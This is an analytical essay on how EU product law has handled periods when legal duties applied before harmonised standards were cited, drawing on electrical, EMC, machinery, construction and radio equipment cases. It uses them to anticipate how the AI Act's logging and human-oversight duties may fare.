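# EU product rules that applied before their standards were ready, and what they predict for the AI Act's logging and oversight duties

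## How EU product law relies on standards

European Union product law sets the conditions on which firms may sell goods such as toys, lifts and radios throughout the EU. Most of these laws state a required result, for example that parts of a toy for small children must be too large to swallow. They leave the measurements and test methods to standards, which are voluntary technical documents that committees of manufacturers, users and other experts write. Standards take years to write, and legal duties begin on their set dates whether or not the standards are ready. Several times since the 1970s, firms have had to meet a duty, and national inspectors have had to enforce it, before there was an officially recognised standard for meeting it. The same may happen under the EU's AI Act. Its duties on event logs and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's strictest product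 requirements, apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

### The method of 1985 and its recast in 2008

Until the mid-1980s the European Communities, the EU's forerunner, mostly tried to write the technical detail into law, and the member governments had to agree on all of it. In March 1985 Paul Channon, a British trade minister, called the results "disappointingly slow" in a parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard (1985). Six weeks later the Council of the European Communities changed the method in its *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), aiming to stop the spread of "excessively technical separate Directives for each product".

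Under the New Approach, legislators set only essential requirements, which state the results a product must achieve and leave the method open. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the European standards bodies to supply the detail. These are CEN, CENELEC for electrical goods and, since its founding in 1988, ETSI for telecommunications. A standard they write at the Commission's request to support an EU law is called a harmonised standard. The standard takes legal effect when the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a step known as citation. From then on, national authorities must presume that a product which follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, unless someone proves otherwise. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity.

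The standard remains voluntary, but under the 1985 resolution a manufacturer who does not follow it "has an obligation to prove that his products conform".

The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the cited standard addresses, so a maker can follow the standard fully and still break another requirement. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, from the German body that represents workplace safety interests in standards work, warns that citation does not guarantee full coverage. The Commission can also issue a restricted citation, which withholds legal effect from named parts of a standard.

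*Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) set out the present form of the method in model clauses for later product laws. It does not bind future legislators. Parliament and the Council made a "clear political commitment" to use the clauses, but kept the freedom to depart from them where the needs of a sector, such as medical devices or construction products, justified it.

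Both texts allow for a standards gap, a period in which a legal duty applies but no cited standard covers it. In 1985, ministers wanted essential requirements precise enough to be enforced and for certification bodies to work from "in the absence of standards". The 2008 decision contains nearly the same requirement. As a stopgap, the 1985 resolution also let a member state put forward one of its national standards. After consulting a committee of national officials, the Commission could grant that standard the presumption of conformity until a European one was available. The 2008 model clause gives the presumption only to harmonised standards.

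Gaps remain likely because standards are slow to develop. The Commission puts the average time at six years, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that it expects to cut the average to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines and let interim documents support a claim of conformity while the full standard is being prepared. It would also repeal the present law, Regulation 1025/2012. Adach (2026) points out in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that even the legal status of harmonised standards has become somewhat uncertain under that law. The new regulation was still a proposal on 3 December 2026, when three small-business associations called for changes to it in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation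 Regulation* (2026).

Many laws allow less than four years. The Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of connected products, gives makers three years before its main duties apply. In July 2026 the Commission published a draft amendment that would give the standards bodies two more months for the standards due that year, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) reported. Such an amendment cannot change the dates in the law itself, so makers would have less time to work with a finished standard before their duties apply.

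### One toy, with a cited standard and without

The Toy Safety Directive of 2009 still governs a wooden car for two-year-olds, for example, because the replacement regulation applies only from 1 August 2030, as the law firm MAAK notes. Under the directive, the car and any part that comes off it must be too large for a child to swallow or inhale.

Suppose first that the maker uses EN 71-1, the European standard on the mechanical safety of toys. A laboratory pulls and twists the wheels, drops the car, and puts any piece that comes off into a small cylinder modelled on a young child's throat. If any piece fits entirely inside, the car fails. The maker files the test report with the drawings and a hazard analysis, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the car. If cited standards cover all the safety requirements relevant to the car, and the maker has applied them in full,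 nobody outside the company has to examine it before sale.

An inspector from a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products already on the market, can buy the car and run the same test. If a wheel comes off and fits the cylinder, the maker loses the presumption and needs other proof that the wheel is safe, which few makers will have. If the car passes but the inspector still thinks it dangerous, the authority can take it off the market, but it then has to argue that the standard itself falls short. The Commission decides whether to restrict or withdraw the standard's citation.

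Now suppose that no cited standard covers small parts. The legal duty is the same, and a toy car with loose wheels that a child could swallow is still illegal, but the maker needs different evidence. It must choose a test and justify its assumptions about how hard a two-year-old pulls, how wide the throat is and how much margin is enough. It may borrow a method from an American standard, but it has to explain why that method shows that the toy meets the European requirement.

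The Toy Safety Directive then also requires the maker to submit the car to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale. The notified body checks the design and a sample against the essential requirements and issues a certificate if they meet them. The same requirement applies if the standard's citation is restricted or if the maker applies only part of the standard.

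EU product laws differ on whether a product that follows no standard needs an outside assessor. In 1985 the Council of the European Communities intended that such a product would need an attestation from an independent body. In 2008 the European Parliament and Council instead gave legislators a set of assessment procedures to choose from for each law, based on the type of product, its risks and the burden on the maker. Where a law doesn't require an outside assessor, the maker writes a longer file and still assesses its own product.

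Without a standard, the authority's position is stronger on paper, because it has no presumption to overcome and can require the maker to hand over all the documents needed to demonstrate conformity. But an order against a product must state its exact grounds, so the authority has to settle what "too large to swallow" means in millimetres and newtons before it can find that the car fails. The maker's laboratory can reply with a different method and a different answer. The 1985 resolution listed three possible causes for a state to report when it acted against a product: the product followed no standard and broke the requirements, the maker applied a standard wrongly, or the standard was defective. Proving that a maker applied a standard wrongly is largely a matter of measurement, but to prove a breach of the bare requirement, an authority must also win an argument about what the requirement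 means.

The toy requirement is fairly easy to check without a standard, because anyone can measure a wheel. An inspector has much less to go on when the law requires a product to be "appropriate" or "sufficient" in some respect. Both founding texts allow the level of detail to vary with the subject, so the damage from a missing standard should depend heavily on how the legislators worded the duty.

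### Five responses to a gap

Postponement is the only response that removes the duty. Whoever set the date has to change it. That is usually the European Parliament and the Council, but the Commission can change a date it set in its own act. Authorities have no breach to prove until the new date. The change also has to take effect before the original date. The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to the dates given above. The Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Council final green light on AI Omnibus*. It took effect on 27 July, as MLex's *EU legislative package to simplify AI rules to come into force* (2026) reported, six days before most of the original duties would have begun.

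Common specifications come closest to replacing a cited standard. They are technical requirements that the Commission adopts in a binding legal act, usually where standards are missing or inadequate. In June 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed a text that would add this option to product laws that lack it (Council of the European Union, *Omnibus IV*, 2026). Under that text, a maker who follows a common specification gets a presumption of conformity, but makers may use other methods. Individual laws can give common specifications more force. The negotiators described them as an "exceptional fall-back solution", and the Commission must normally ask the standards bodies for a standard first. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), in *Common Specifications*, wanted them limited to well-defined exceptions, with clearer safeguards for openness in the drafting.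 Its concern is reasonable, since the Commission can act faster than a standards committee partly because it needs fewer people to agree.

Official guidance creates neither duties nor a presumption of conformity. The best-known example is the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules. The accountancy body ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022) calls it non-binding but key to interpretation, which seems fair. Following the guide gives an inspector a respectable argument and a manufacturer evidence of good faith, but neither can rely on it against the wording of the law, which the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret. The law firm Noerr's *EU's new Blue Guide* objects that the Commission has sometimes used the guide to stretch legal definitions beyond their text. Noerr adds that the guide helps firms little where it merely repeats the law.

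Firms can also use industry or international standards that the Commission has not cited. A maker can put these in its file as evidence of good practice, but an authority can still find them insufficient, even if they are technically excellent, because a standard's legal effect comes from official recognition and not from its contents. Britain since Brexit is an example. Under the government's guidance, *Using harmonised standards for placing CE marked products in Great Britain* (2025), a CE-marked product that follows an EU harmonised standard gets no presumption of conformity with British regulations. That presumption applies only to products that carry Britain's UKCA mark and follow a standard designated there.

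The remaining response is case-by-case assessment by a notified body, as with the wooden car. Where a law requires a certificate, the maker cannot lawfully sell without it. The certificate covers only the product or design that the body examined, so it does not help the next maker with the same problem. It also does not protect the product from later action. Under the 1985 resolution, states were to accept certified products as conforming, but they could withdraw a dangerous one and take action against the body that had certified it. The difficulty of interpretation also remains, because the notified body has to interpret the bare requirement just as the inspector would.

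### Four tests of enforcement quality

To test whether a missing standard weakens enforcement, we need to break "enforcement" into things we can observe: whether authorities check products, whether they can prove a breach, whether they reach the same result across countries, and whether compliant products stay available.

Most products reach the market without prior official control, so later checks matter. In 1985 ministers relied on spot checks, and the 2008 decision makes member states responsible for giving their authorities enough powers and resources. Counts of inspections, laboratory tests and requests for documents show whether checks take place. A low count is not by itself evidence of a missing standard, since an authority with no budget will inspect little whether or not a standard exists.

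Orders that rest on an essential requirement and survive a challenge show that authorities can prove a breach of that requirement. Paperwork offences, such as a missing CE mark or declaration, belong in a separate count because an inspector can establish them without a technical standard. If authorities pursue mostly paperwork offences before standards are ready, they may be unable to prove anything more serious. But they also pursue many paperwork offences in ordinary times, so their record during the gap should be compared with their own record before or after it.

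Enforcement is inconsistent when one country bans a product that its neighbour leaves on sale. The safeguard procedure is meant to prevent this. A state that acts against a product informs the Commission, and if the Commission finds the measure justified, the other states must act too. Notified bodies can also be inconsistent with one another. In 2008 the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the existing criteria for these bodies had not ensured uniformly high performance.

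Availability concerns products that meet the requirements but cannot reach buyers, for instance because their makers are waiting for a certificate. The disappearance of unsafe products counts as a success. Availability can also conflict with the other three tests. Postponing the requirements keeps every product on sale but leaves the authorities with nothing to enforce. Requiring certificates when there are too few notified bodies to issue them can take sound products off the market.

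## The first gaps: electrical goods, machinery and construction products, 1973 to 2001

Missing standards were a problem before the New Approach existed. In 1973 the member states agreed a safety law for electrical goods that relied on standards for its technical detail and specified what authorities should accept until those standards were ready. Three laws of 1988 and 1989, on construction products, electromagnetic interference and machinery, dealt with the gap differently, and mostly with less success.

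### Electrical goods

*Council Directive 73/23/EEC* (1973), known as the Low Voltage Directive, covered most equipment rated between 50 and 1,000 volts for alternating current, including nearly everything that plugs into a household socket. Its main requirement was that equipment follow good engineering practice and not endanger people, domestic animals or property when properly installed, maintained and used. An annex added objectives, such as insulation suited to foreseeable conditions, but gave no measurements.

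Articles 5 to 7 listed, in a fixed order, what national authorities had to accept as meeting that duty. Harmonised standards came first. In 1973 these were standards that national standards bodies had drawn up by common agreement and published in their own countries. The Official Journal listed them only for information, so they took effect without the citation that later laws required.

Where no harmonised standard existed yet, authorities had to accept equipment that followed the safety provisions of either the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) or an international commission on approval rules for electrical equipment (CEE). The European Commission sent these provisions to the member states, which had three months to object on safety grounds. Provisions that no state objected to were published in the Official Journal.

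If there was no international provision either, authorities had to accept equipment that followed the national standards of the member state where it was made, provided it was as safe as their own country required. An Italian heater built to an Italian standard could therefore go on sale in France, unless the French authority found that the standard gave less protection than French rules did.

This order left few products without a benchmark because its last step used existing documents. Some member states regulated electrical safety through binding provisions and others by referring to national standards, so the directive could work without new documents. But a manufacturer outside the Community had no member state of manufacture and could not use the last step, and a new kind of appliance might have no standard anywhere. In these cases, Article 8 allowed manufacturers to sell any equipment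 that met the main duty. If an authority challenged the product, the manufacturer could submit a report from a body designated by a member state. The toy rules, by contrast, require a manufacturer without a standard to get an outside examination before sale.

The order's weak point was consistency, because two heaters in the same shop could follow different countries' standards, and each receiving authority could decide for itself whether they were equally safe. When states disagreed over a ban, the Commission obtained an opinion from a body outside the countries concerned, but could then issue only its own recommendations or opinions. On paper, the order did more to help inspectors prove a breach than to make countries agree, though only inspection results could show how much inspectors used it.

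The directive's preamble described the fallbacks as transitional, but they lasted. *Directive 2006/95/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2006), which consolidated the directive and its amendments, still included the fallback to international provisions, and European Commission guidelines describe the content of the two laws as identical.

### Electromagnetic interference

Electrical equipment can also disturb other equipment, as when a motor causes crackling on a nearby radio. *Council Directive 89/336/EEC* (1989), on electromagnetic compatibility (EMC), set two requirements. The disturbance a product generates must be low enough for radios, telecommunications equipment and other apparatus to work as intended, and the product must have an "adequate" level of immunity to outside disturbance. Neither requirement contains a number, so a laboratory has to choose frequencies, distances and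 limits to test a product against them. Member states had to apply the directive from 1 January 1992.

The Council expected some standards to be late, so it included in the directive the stopgap from its 1985 resolution. Where no harmonised standard existed, the Commission could give a national standard the presumption of conformity. This was stricter than the rule for electrical safety, because a national standard had no effect until the Commission approved it. The directive also allowed products whose standards did not yet exist to remain under the existing national arrangements for an extra year, until 31 December 1992.

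A maker who followed no standard, or only part of one, could instead prepare a technical construction file. The file described the apparatus and explained how the maker had ensured that it met the requirements. It also had to include a technical report or certificate from a competent body, an organisation that a member state recognised as having the necessary skill and independence. The maker then signed the same declaration as a firm that had followed a standard. The maker had to have the file ready for the authorities as soon as the product went on the market and keep it available for ten years.

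The construction file moved the argument over what "adequate" meant earlier, because the competent body had to take a view on each product before it was sold. An inspector could then read which tests the maker had used and why, instead of starting with nothing. But the directive required authorities to presume that a product with such a file met the requirements, so an inspector who disagreed with the competent body had to prove that the product did not. The procedure also did not ensure that two competent bodies would choose the same limits for similar products.

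Engineers foresaw these difficulties. A few months before the start date, Marshman (1991), of the University of York's electronics centre, wrote in *Achieving Compliance with the European Community Directive on EMC* that the directive would take effect "whether standards exist or not". Emissions standards covered household appliances, lighting, information technology and several other product groups. Immunity standards covered fewer groups, and the generic standards, for products with no standard of their own, were still drafts. Large installations such as telephone exchanges and rail traction equipment had no suitable standards. These products most needed the construction file, yet Marshman counted the rules on the file and on competent bodies among the main uncertainties.

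The Commission responded to such complaints by agreeing in December 1990 to draft a longer transition, and by producing a draft document in June 1991 that explained the directive's scope and terms. It formally proposed the longer transition on 31 May 1991, and the European Parliament approved the text with three amendments on 9 March 1992, according to CORDIS's *Electromagnetic compatibility*. The Council adopted it on 28 April.

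That amendment, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 92/31/EEC* (1992), stated that the harmonised standards "will not be available by the date of application". Its other reasons were that the original transition was inadequate and that makers needed time to sell their stock. Until 31 December 1995, member states had to allow the sale of apparatus that met the national regulations in force on their territory on 30 June 1992. A maker could follow the directive and sell across the single market, or follow the old rules of each country where it wanted to sell.

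Laser Focus World's *EU directive challenges manufacturers* instead attributes the delay to manufacturers' technical problems in complying. The Council's own reasons are better evidence of why it acted, but both accounts can be right. A firm trying to reach "adequate" immunity without a settled test has a technical problem caused partly by the missing standard.

The amendment came almost four months after the directive's start date, and member states had up to six months more to apply it. The original text had already removed most of the danger by letting products without standards stay under national rules for a year. Without that year, their makers would have needed a construction file and a competent body's report from the first day, under rules that few people yet understood.

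Enforcement during the transition depended on the national rules it preserved. According to the 1989 directive, "some" member states had mandatory limits on interference, which implies that others had none. In Britain, Marshman judged the existing provisions inadequate and described enforcement as "complaint driven", though he thought random checks would be necessary under the new directive. Authorities relying on such rules could keep working through 1995, but they often had no immunity requirement to enforce.

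### Machinery

The first Machinery Directive, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 89/392/EEC* (1989), pointed manufacturers to national standards where no harmonised standards existed, but gave those national standards no legal force. Member states had to take "any steps they deem necessary" to tell the parties concerned about existing national standards that they regarded as important or relevant, so a state could decide to do very little.

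Most makers could sell without a standard. For an ordinary machine, the maker compiled a technical file, signed a declaration and affixed the CE mark, which the directive called the EC mark. Authorities had to treat a machine with the mark and the declaration as conforming, whether or not it followed a standard. For listed types of higher-risk machine, if there was no standard, an approved body had to examine an example before sale. A maker that had followed harmonised standards could submit its file to that body instead.

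This arrangement kept machines available but left inspectors without harmonised standards to check them against. The Council wrote that such standards were desirable partly "to allow inspection for conformity to the essential requirements". An authority had the same problem as with the toy car. It could easily show that a press with no guard was dangerous, but would find it much harder to prove this of a press whose guard the inspector considered slightly too far from the blade.

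Machinery also had a transition period. The directive was due to apply from 31 December 1992, but an amendment provided for member states to admit machines built to the national rules in force on that date. The directive became fully applicable only on 1 January 1995, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* for a later machinery law.

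### Construction products

Unlike the other three directives, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 89/106/EEC* (1989), the Construction Products Directive, applied its essential requirements to finished buildings and civil engineering works. There were six, including stability, fire safety and protection against noise. A product was fit for use if a properly designed and built structure containing it could meet them. But a cement maker does not know what its customers will build, so it cannot show that the structure will be stable.

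The directive therefore relied on technical committees, with members from each state, to translate requirements for buildings into properties of products. They would do this in "interpretative documents", drafted on the Commission's instructions. According to *A Guide to the Construction Products Directive* (Delaney and van de Zande, 2004), committees could write standards for individual products only after that. The Commission also had to decide how much outside testing each family of products needed and state this in its mandate, the formal request to the standards bodies. At least one of these mandates dates from November 1996, more than five years after the directive's deadline of 27 June 1991.

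CEN adopted the first harmonised standard for a construction product, EN 197-1 on common cements, in 2000, according to CEN (2008). Cement makers could use it for CE marking from about 2001. The directive therefore had almost no practical effect on ordinary products for the first ten years after the deadline.

The construction products directive allowed substitutes for harmonised standards. As under the EMC directive, the Commission could approve national specifications. A manufacturer could also apply for a European technical approval, which assessed one product for one use and was normally valid for five years. Delaney and van de Zande describe the directive as offering manufacturers more than one technical path.

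Manufacturers had few alternatives to harmonised standards. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2008), written to support a replacement for the directive, lists only harmonised standards and technical approvals as a basis for CE marking, which suggests that recognised national specifications were never important in practice. Unlike a machine maker, a maker of construction products could not declare conformity directly with the essential requirements. Technical approvals were an exception for innovative products and for those that differed significantly from a standard. Once the Commission had requested a standard, a product still waiting for it could get an approval only if guidelines for that type of approval existed or the Commission gave special permission.

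Approvals were also expensive. According to the European Commission, one guideline cost several hundred thousand euros, and a manufacturer often paid tens of thousands for the approval itself. The approval bodies devised a shorter procedure that needed no guideline, though some users found it bureaucratic too. For manufacturers of common products such as bricks or windows, the only sensible option was usually to wait for the standard.

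Buildings were still regulated during the delay, because Article 6 required member states to admit products that satisfied their national provisions until European specifications arrived. Inspectors therefore went on enforcing the rules they already knew. The delay hindered trade between countries, because a maker had to satisfy each country's rules separately. To ease this, the directive let an approved body in the maker's country test a product by the destination country's methods and required the destination to accept the result, but only on request and in individual cases.

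It is hard to say how much the delay reduced trade. The European Commission reported that, across thirteen product families, the share of construction products crossing borders within the European Economic Area rose from 21% in 1995 to 28% in 2005. About half of that period came before the first standard, which covered cement. Only 8% of cement still crossed borders in 2005, compared with 90% of structural steel, so other factors, presumably including weight and transport costs, matter a great deal. The Commission called the economic data behind its assessment vague and unreliable.

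Governments and EU institutions noticed the problem early. On the day of the deadline, a British minister told Parliament that the UK would implement the directive "somewhat later", around the turn of the year (Hansard, 1991). The Commission published a report on the directive's application in May 1996, and the European Parliament adopted a resolution on it in November 1997 (Parltrack, *Construction products*). By 2008 the Commission was blaming "substantial delays" at the standards and approval bodies, as well as widespread misunderstanding of the directive. This seems only partly fair, because the directive required interpretative documents and mandates before the standards, and the Commission was responsible for both.

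Firms still wanted common EU rules. Nearly all of the more than 300 replies to a public consultation in 2006 supported a harmonised framework, and respondents generally thought that mutual recognition of national rules worked badly without one. They also wanted to keep technical approvals, but with a lighter procedure.

### Did the law name a substitute in advance?

| Law | Substitute named in the text | Further step before it counted | Other rules makers could use meanwhile |
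|---|---|---|---|
| Low Voltage Directive (1973) | International provisions, then national standards of the country of manufacture | States could object to international provisions; the receiving authority judged whether national standards were equally safe | Direct compliance with the main duty |
| EMC directive (1989) | National standards; technical construction file | Commission approval for each standard; a competent body's report for each file | National rules, until the end of 1995 |
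| Machinery Directive (1989) | None with legal force | None | Maker's own file and declaration; national rules, until the end of 1994 |
| Construction Products Directive (1988) | National specifications; European technical approvals | Commission approval for each specification; an approval body's assessment for each product | National rules, until European specifications arrived |

Three of the four laws named a substitute with legal force, but that alone was not enough to fill the gap. The Low Voltage Directive differed from the others because its last substitute already existed and had legal effect without any EU-level decision. The EMC and construction directives also allowed the use of national documents, but only after the Commission had approved them, and in both cases manufacturers ended up relying mainly on old national rules. If approved national standards had filled the EMC gap,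 the Council would have had much less reason to extend the transition.

The fallback order may have worked because electrical safety was an easy subject, rather than because the fallback was well designed. It was an old field with international rules to borrow, while building methods vary with climate and local tradition, a point made in the construction directive. EMC is some evidence against this explanation, because most of its standards also came from an international committee and were late anyway. Four laws are too few to separate the effect of a fallback's design from that of its subject's maturity, and the two probably go together, since legislators can only name a substitute that somebody has already written.

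National rules have the same limit when used as a stopgap. They worked tolerably for construction products for a decade because every country already regulated building. They worked much less well for immunity to interference because some countries had no rules on it.

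## Radio equipment: two late sets of standards, 2016 to 2025

In the 1990s many standards were missing because nobody had written them, but this was much less true of radio equipment. When the EU replaced its radio equipment law in 2014, more than 250 harmonised standards supported the old law, and the Commission thought they needed only limited changes. Yet halfway through the transition to the new law, it had cited only about one in ten of the standards that makers wanted. In 2021 the Commission added cybersecurity duties to the same law, which created the risk of a second gap, this time with no harmonised standards to build on.

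### The deadline of June 2017

The Radio Equipment Directive (2014/53/EU) covers most products that deliberately send or receive radio waves, such as phones, Wi-Fi routers and satellite navigation devices. Article 3 sets out its essential requirements. Paragraph 1 covers safety and electromagnetic compatibility, and paragraph 2 covers efficient use of the radio spectrum. Paragraph 3 lists further requirements, such as protection of privacy, which bind manufacturers only once the Commission activates them for particular kinds of product.

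The directive applied from 13 June 2016, but manufacturers could follow its 1999 predecessor instead until 12 June 2017.

Under Article 17, a missing standard immediately limited makers' ability to assess their own products (European Union, 2024). A maker may always assess its own product for safety and electromagnetic compatibility, but it may do so for spectrum use and the activated requirements only if it has applied cited standards in full. Otherwise a notified body must either examine the design or approve the maker's quality system. A maker could therefore need an outside assessor for a Bluetooth speaker one month and not need one for the same speaker the next, because the Commission had cited a standard in between.

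The Commission sent its formal request to CENELEC and ETSI on 4 August 2015, more than fourteen months after the directive's publication, and set a deadline of 15 March 2016. The Commission's *On the operation of the Radio Equipment Directive 2014/53/EU* (2018) counts 187 standards that needed updating, 161 of them at ETSI. Seven months was very little time to revise that many standards by committee, even though, according to the report, the Commission had consulted both bodies while preparing the request, so they knew they had to start early.

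In December 2016, DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for digital technology firms, wrote in its *Open letter on the Radio Equipment Directive* (2016) that 23 out of more than 200 standards had been cited. Two days later Orgalim, the engineering industries' association, counted 26 in its *Letter to European Commissioners on the absence of harmonised standards* (2016). Both wanted more time, and DIGITALEUROPE asked for at least one extra year and ideally two, because firms typically needed that long to design and test products for a new directive. But the directive itself set the transition dates, so only the Parliament and the Council could change them, and they did not.

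The Commission turned to guidance and partial citations instead. It had held a workshop for about 100 participants in November 2014 and published answers to their questions. On 27 April 2017 it published a list of frequently asked questions about the transition, and national regulators such as the Czech Telecommunication Office, in its *Frequently asked questions*, referred companies to it. The full guide to the directive came out in May 2017, too late to influence the design of products that had to comply when the transition ended in June.

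The partial citations helped more. According to the British trade association techUK (2017), the Commission offered in late December 2016 to carry over standards from the old directive for 18 months if ETSI published a timetable for replacing them. On 8 June 2017, five days before the old directive stopped being an option, the Commission cited a group of older standards with a restriction. The new directive set requirements for the performance of radio receivers that these standards did not fully cover, so the citation gave no presumption of conformity on that point.

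One of them, a standard for on-site paging systems, still referred to the old directive in its title. The *Radio Equipment Directive 2014/53/EU summary list of harmonised standards* gives 28 February 2019 as the end of the standard's citation, so it served as a stopgap for about twenty months. A maker using it could assess its own compliance with most of the radio requirements but needed a notified body for the receiver.

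ETSI did not deliver a new version of the standard for 5 GHz Wi-Fi equipment until May 2017, and the Commission gave makers a separate transition period to adapt. The position had changed greatly by 13 June, when ETSI (2017) announced that the Commission had cited 140 of its standards, covering most types of radio equipment. The Commission's own count was 134 by the end of the transition, which it noted was more than the 125 ETSI standards cited under the old directive but fewer than the 161 it said ETSI had to update.

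### Cost and supply

DIGITALEUROPE (2017) had warned in May that devices with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS might not be available to buy after 13 June. TechUK reported that companies doubted that enough notified bodies had the capacity and expertise to handle all the affected products. In *RE-D*, the German digital association Bitkom stressed that self-assessment depended entirely on harmonised standards and that many of the manufacturers were small or medium-sized firms.

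The Commission reported no shortage when it reviewed the directive in November 2018. There were 61 notified bodies by the end of the transition and 70 by April 2018, and the Commission had "never received any information" that they were overloaded. The lack of reports is weak evidence, since a manufacturer facing a long queue might complain to its trade association or simply wait. But the Commission would surely have heard if phones and routers had disappeared from the shops.

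The transition probably explains much of this. Makers preferred the old directive until the last day they could use it, and equipment already on the market by then could stay on sale. In the 2018 review, the Commission found that the vast majority of radio equipment on sale had still been assessed under the old rules. The standards cited in the late rush covered much of the equipment that came next.

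The cost is harder to judge. Orgalim told the Commission in a December 2016 letter that makers were already paying for certification they would not have needed if the standards had been cited, but it gave no amount. The Commission noted that firms had often gone to notified bodies voluntarily, even when they had applied the standards, so the gap may have cost those firms little extra. It would have been hardest on a small maker that normally certified its own products.

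Inspectors had little chance to enforce the new requirements during the gap. Fourteen of the 28 member states had not notified the Commission of their national laws by July 2016, and the last did so only by the end of 2017. The inspection statistics for 2016 concerned the old directive, and the Commission concluded that it could not yet tell whether any type of equipment complied poorly with the new one. The 2017 gap is therefore a better test of certification than of enforcement.

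### James Elliott and the checks before citation

Between four and five months into the radio transition, a case at the Court of Justice of the EU, *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), changed the argument over who was responsible for standards. It concerned an Irish builder's contract to buy rock aggregate from a supplier. The contract required the stone to meet an Irish standard, which was the national version of a harmonised standard under the Construction Products Directive. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret such a standard, since that court's job is to interpret EU law and the harmonised standard was written by CEN, a private organisation.

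On 27 October 2016 the Court decided that it could. It reasoned that the Commission initiates and supervises the drafting of a harmonised standard, and that products meeting a cited standard are presumed to conform and so may be sold throughout the EU. A cited standard therefore "forms part of EU law".

The Court was much more cautious about the contract itself. It held that the presumption exists to let products move freely between member states, so an Irish judge did not have to treat the stone as good quality under Irish sales law. The judge also did not have to follow the standard's test methods when deciding whether the supplier had broken the contract.

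Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards*, written for the German economics ministry in 2020, argues that the phrase "part of EU law" concerns only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. The European Commission read the ruling more broadly in *Harmonised standards* (2018), inferring a duty to follow each standard's development closely and to check that the result complies fully with the law. The Commission's reading is understandable, because the Court relied on its supervision as one reason for treating the standard as EU law, but it is harder to argue that the Court specified how detailed that supervision must be.

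The checks became elaborate. As DIGITALEUROPE (2021) described them, a consultant first assessed the draft standard in great detail, and Ernst & Young, the accounting firm that managed the consultants, checked the quality of the assessment. Commission lawyers and policy officials then made further checks, with more administrative steps before citation. According to the European Commission's *REFIT Scoreboard*, the Commission's internal database in September 2017 contained 596 harmonised standards, across all product laws, that the standards bodies had submitted and the Commission had not cited.

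The trade association DIGITALEUROPE blamed the Commission for "significant delays" in citation. Its *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024) attributed them to the procedures that followed James Elliott and to the Commission's handbook on standardisation. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were more diplomatic. In *CEN CENELEC follow up to IMCO structured dialogue with EVP Séjourné*, they promised to work faster themselves, but asked for a factual account of where the time goes and said some improvements depended on the Commission.

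The Commission replied that many radio standards had arrived late or without the necessary changes. It said that it assessed standards within about a month of formal delivery, and that suitable ones appeared in the Official Journal an average of two to three months after delivery. Both accounts could be accurate, because an average for suitable standards leaves out those the Commission rejected or sent back. TechUK mentioned one such ETSI standard, for products with a separable radio module. The Commission also ran a workshop in January 2017 to show drafters the most common errors, which suggests that it was finding the same faults repeatedly.

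The James Elliott judgment cannot have caused most of the radio delay. Orgalim was already complaining about new Commission procedures on 15 December 2016, seven weeks after the ruling, when 89 standards that ETSI had adopted were waiting for approval. The Commission's handbook dates from October 2015, a year before the ruling. It seems more likely that the Commission had already begun to tighten its checks and that the judgment made them hard to relax. The backlog figures do not separate these causes, because they count the standards waiting at one moment and do not compare waiting times before and after the judgment.

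In November 2018 the Commission tried to make the checks faster while keeping them. It promised to clear the backlog, simplify its internal decisions, issue more guidance and strengthen the system of consultants.

In 2022 France objected to a standard, cited in the EU's Official Journal, for measuring how much radio energy the body absorbs from a phone. The standard let the maker choose any measuring distance from 0 to 5 millimetres, and a larger distance could give a lower reading. The European Commission's *Second Report on the operation of Radio Equipment Directive 2014/53/EU* (2024) records that CENELEC agreed in a technical report that absorption is usually highest at 0 millimetres, and that it undertook to revise the standard. Until a standard like this is corrected, an inspector who measures at 0 millimetres and gets a higher reading has to argue against the legal presumption that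 a phone meeting the standard complies with the directive.

Strict checks do not help when no organisation agrees to write the standard. The Commission activated a requirement for smartphones to pass on accurate location data in emergency calls and asked ETSI for a supporting standard, but ETSI declined. Every maker therefore needed a notified body, and the Commission published guidelines to help those bodies assess phones consistently. This is a sensible use of guidance because there are few assessors and all must apply the same requirement.

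### Cybersecurity duties with a movable date

Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30, which the Commission adopted in October 2021, activated three of the requirements in Article 3(3). Under point (d), equipment must not harm networks or misuse their resources. Point (e) requires safeguards for personal data and privacy, and point (f) requires features that protect against fraud.

Point (d) applies to equipment that can communicate over the internet, and point (f) applies to such equipment if it lets the user transfer money or virtual currency. Point (e) covers internet-connected equipment that processes personal, traffic or location data. According to the British government's *Regulation (EU) 2022/30 factsheet*, point (e) also covers toys, childcare devices and wearables that process such data, even if they don't connect to the internet.

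The duties were to apply from 1 August 2024. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for three standards in August 2022, with a deadline of 30 September 2023. The two bodies asked for more time, and the Commission moved the deadline to 30 June 2024. That would have left makers one month with the finished standards, even if the Commission had cited them immediately. At the request of CEN and CENELEC, the Commission also postponed the duties to 1 August 2025.

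It could do this alone because it had set the date in its own act, whereas the manufacturers who asked for more time in 2016 got only restricted citations. Whether a date is postponed may therefore depend as much on who set it as on how late the standards are.

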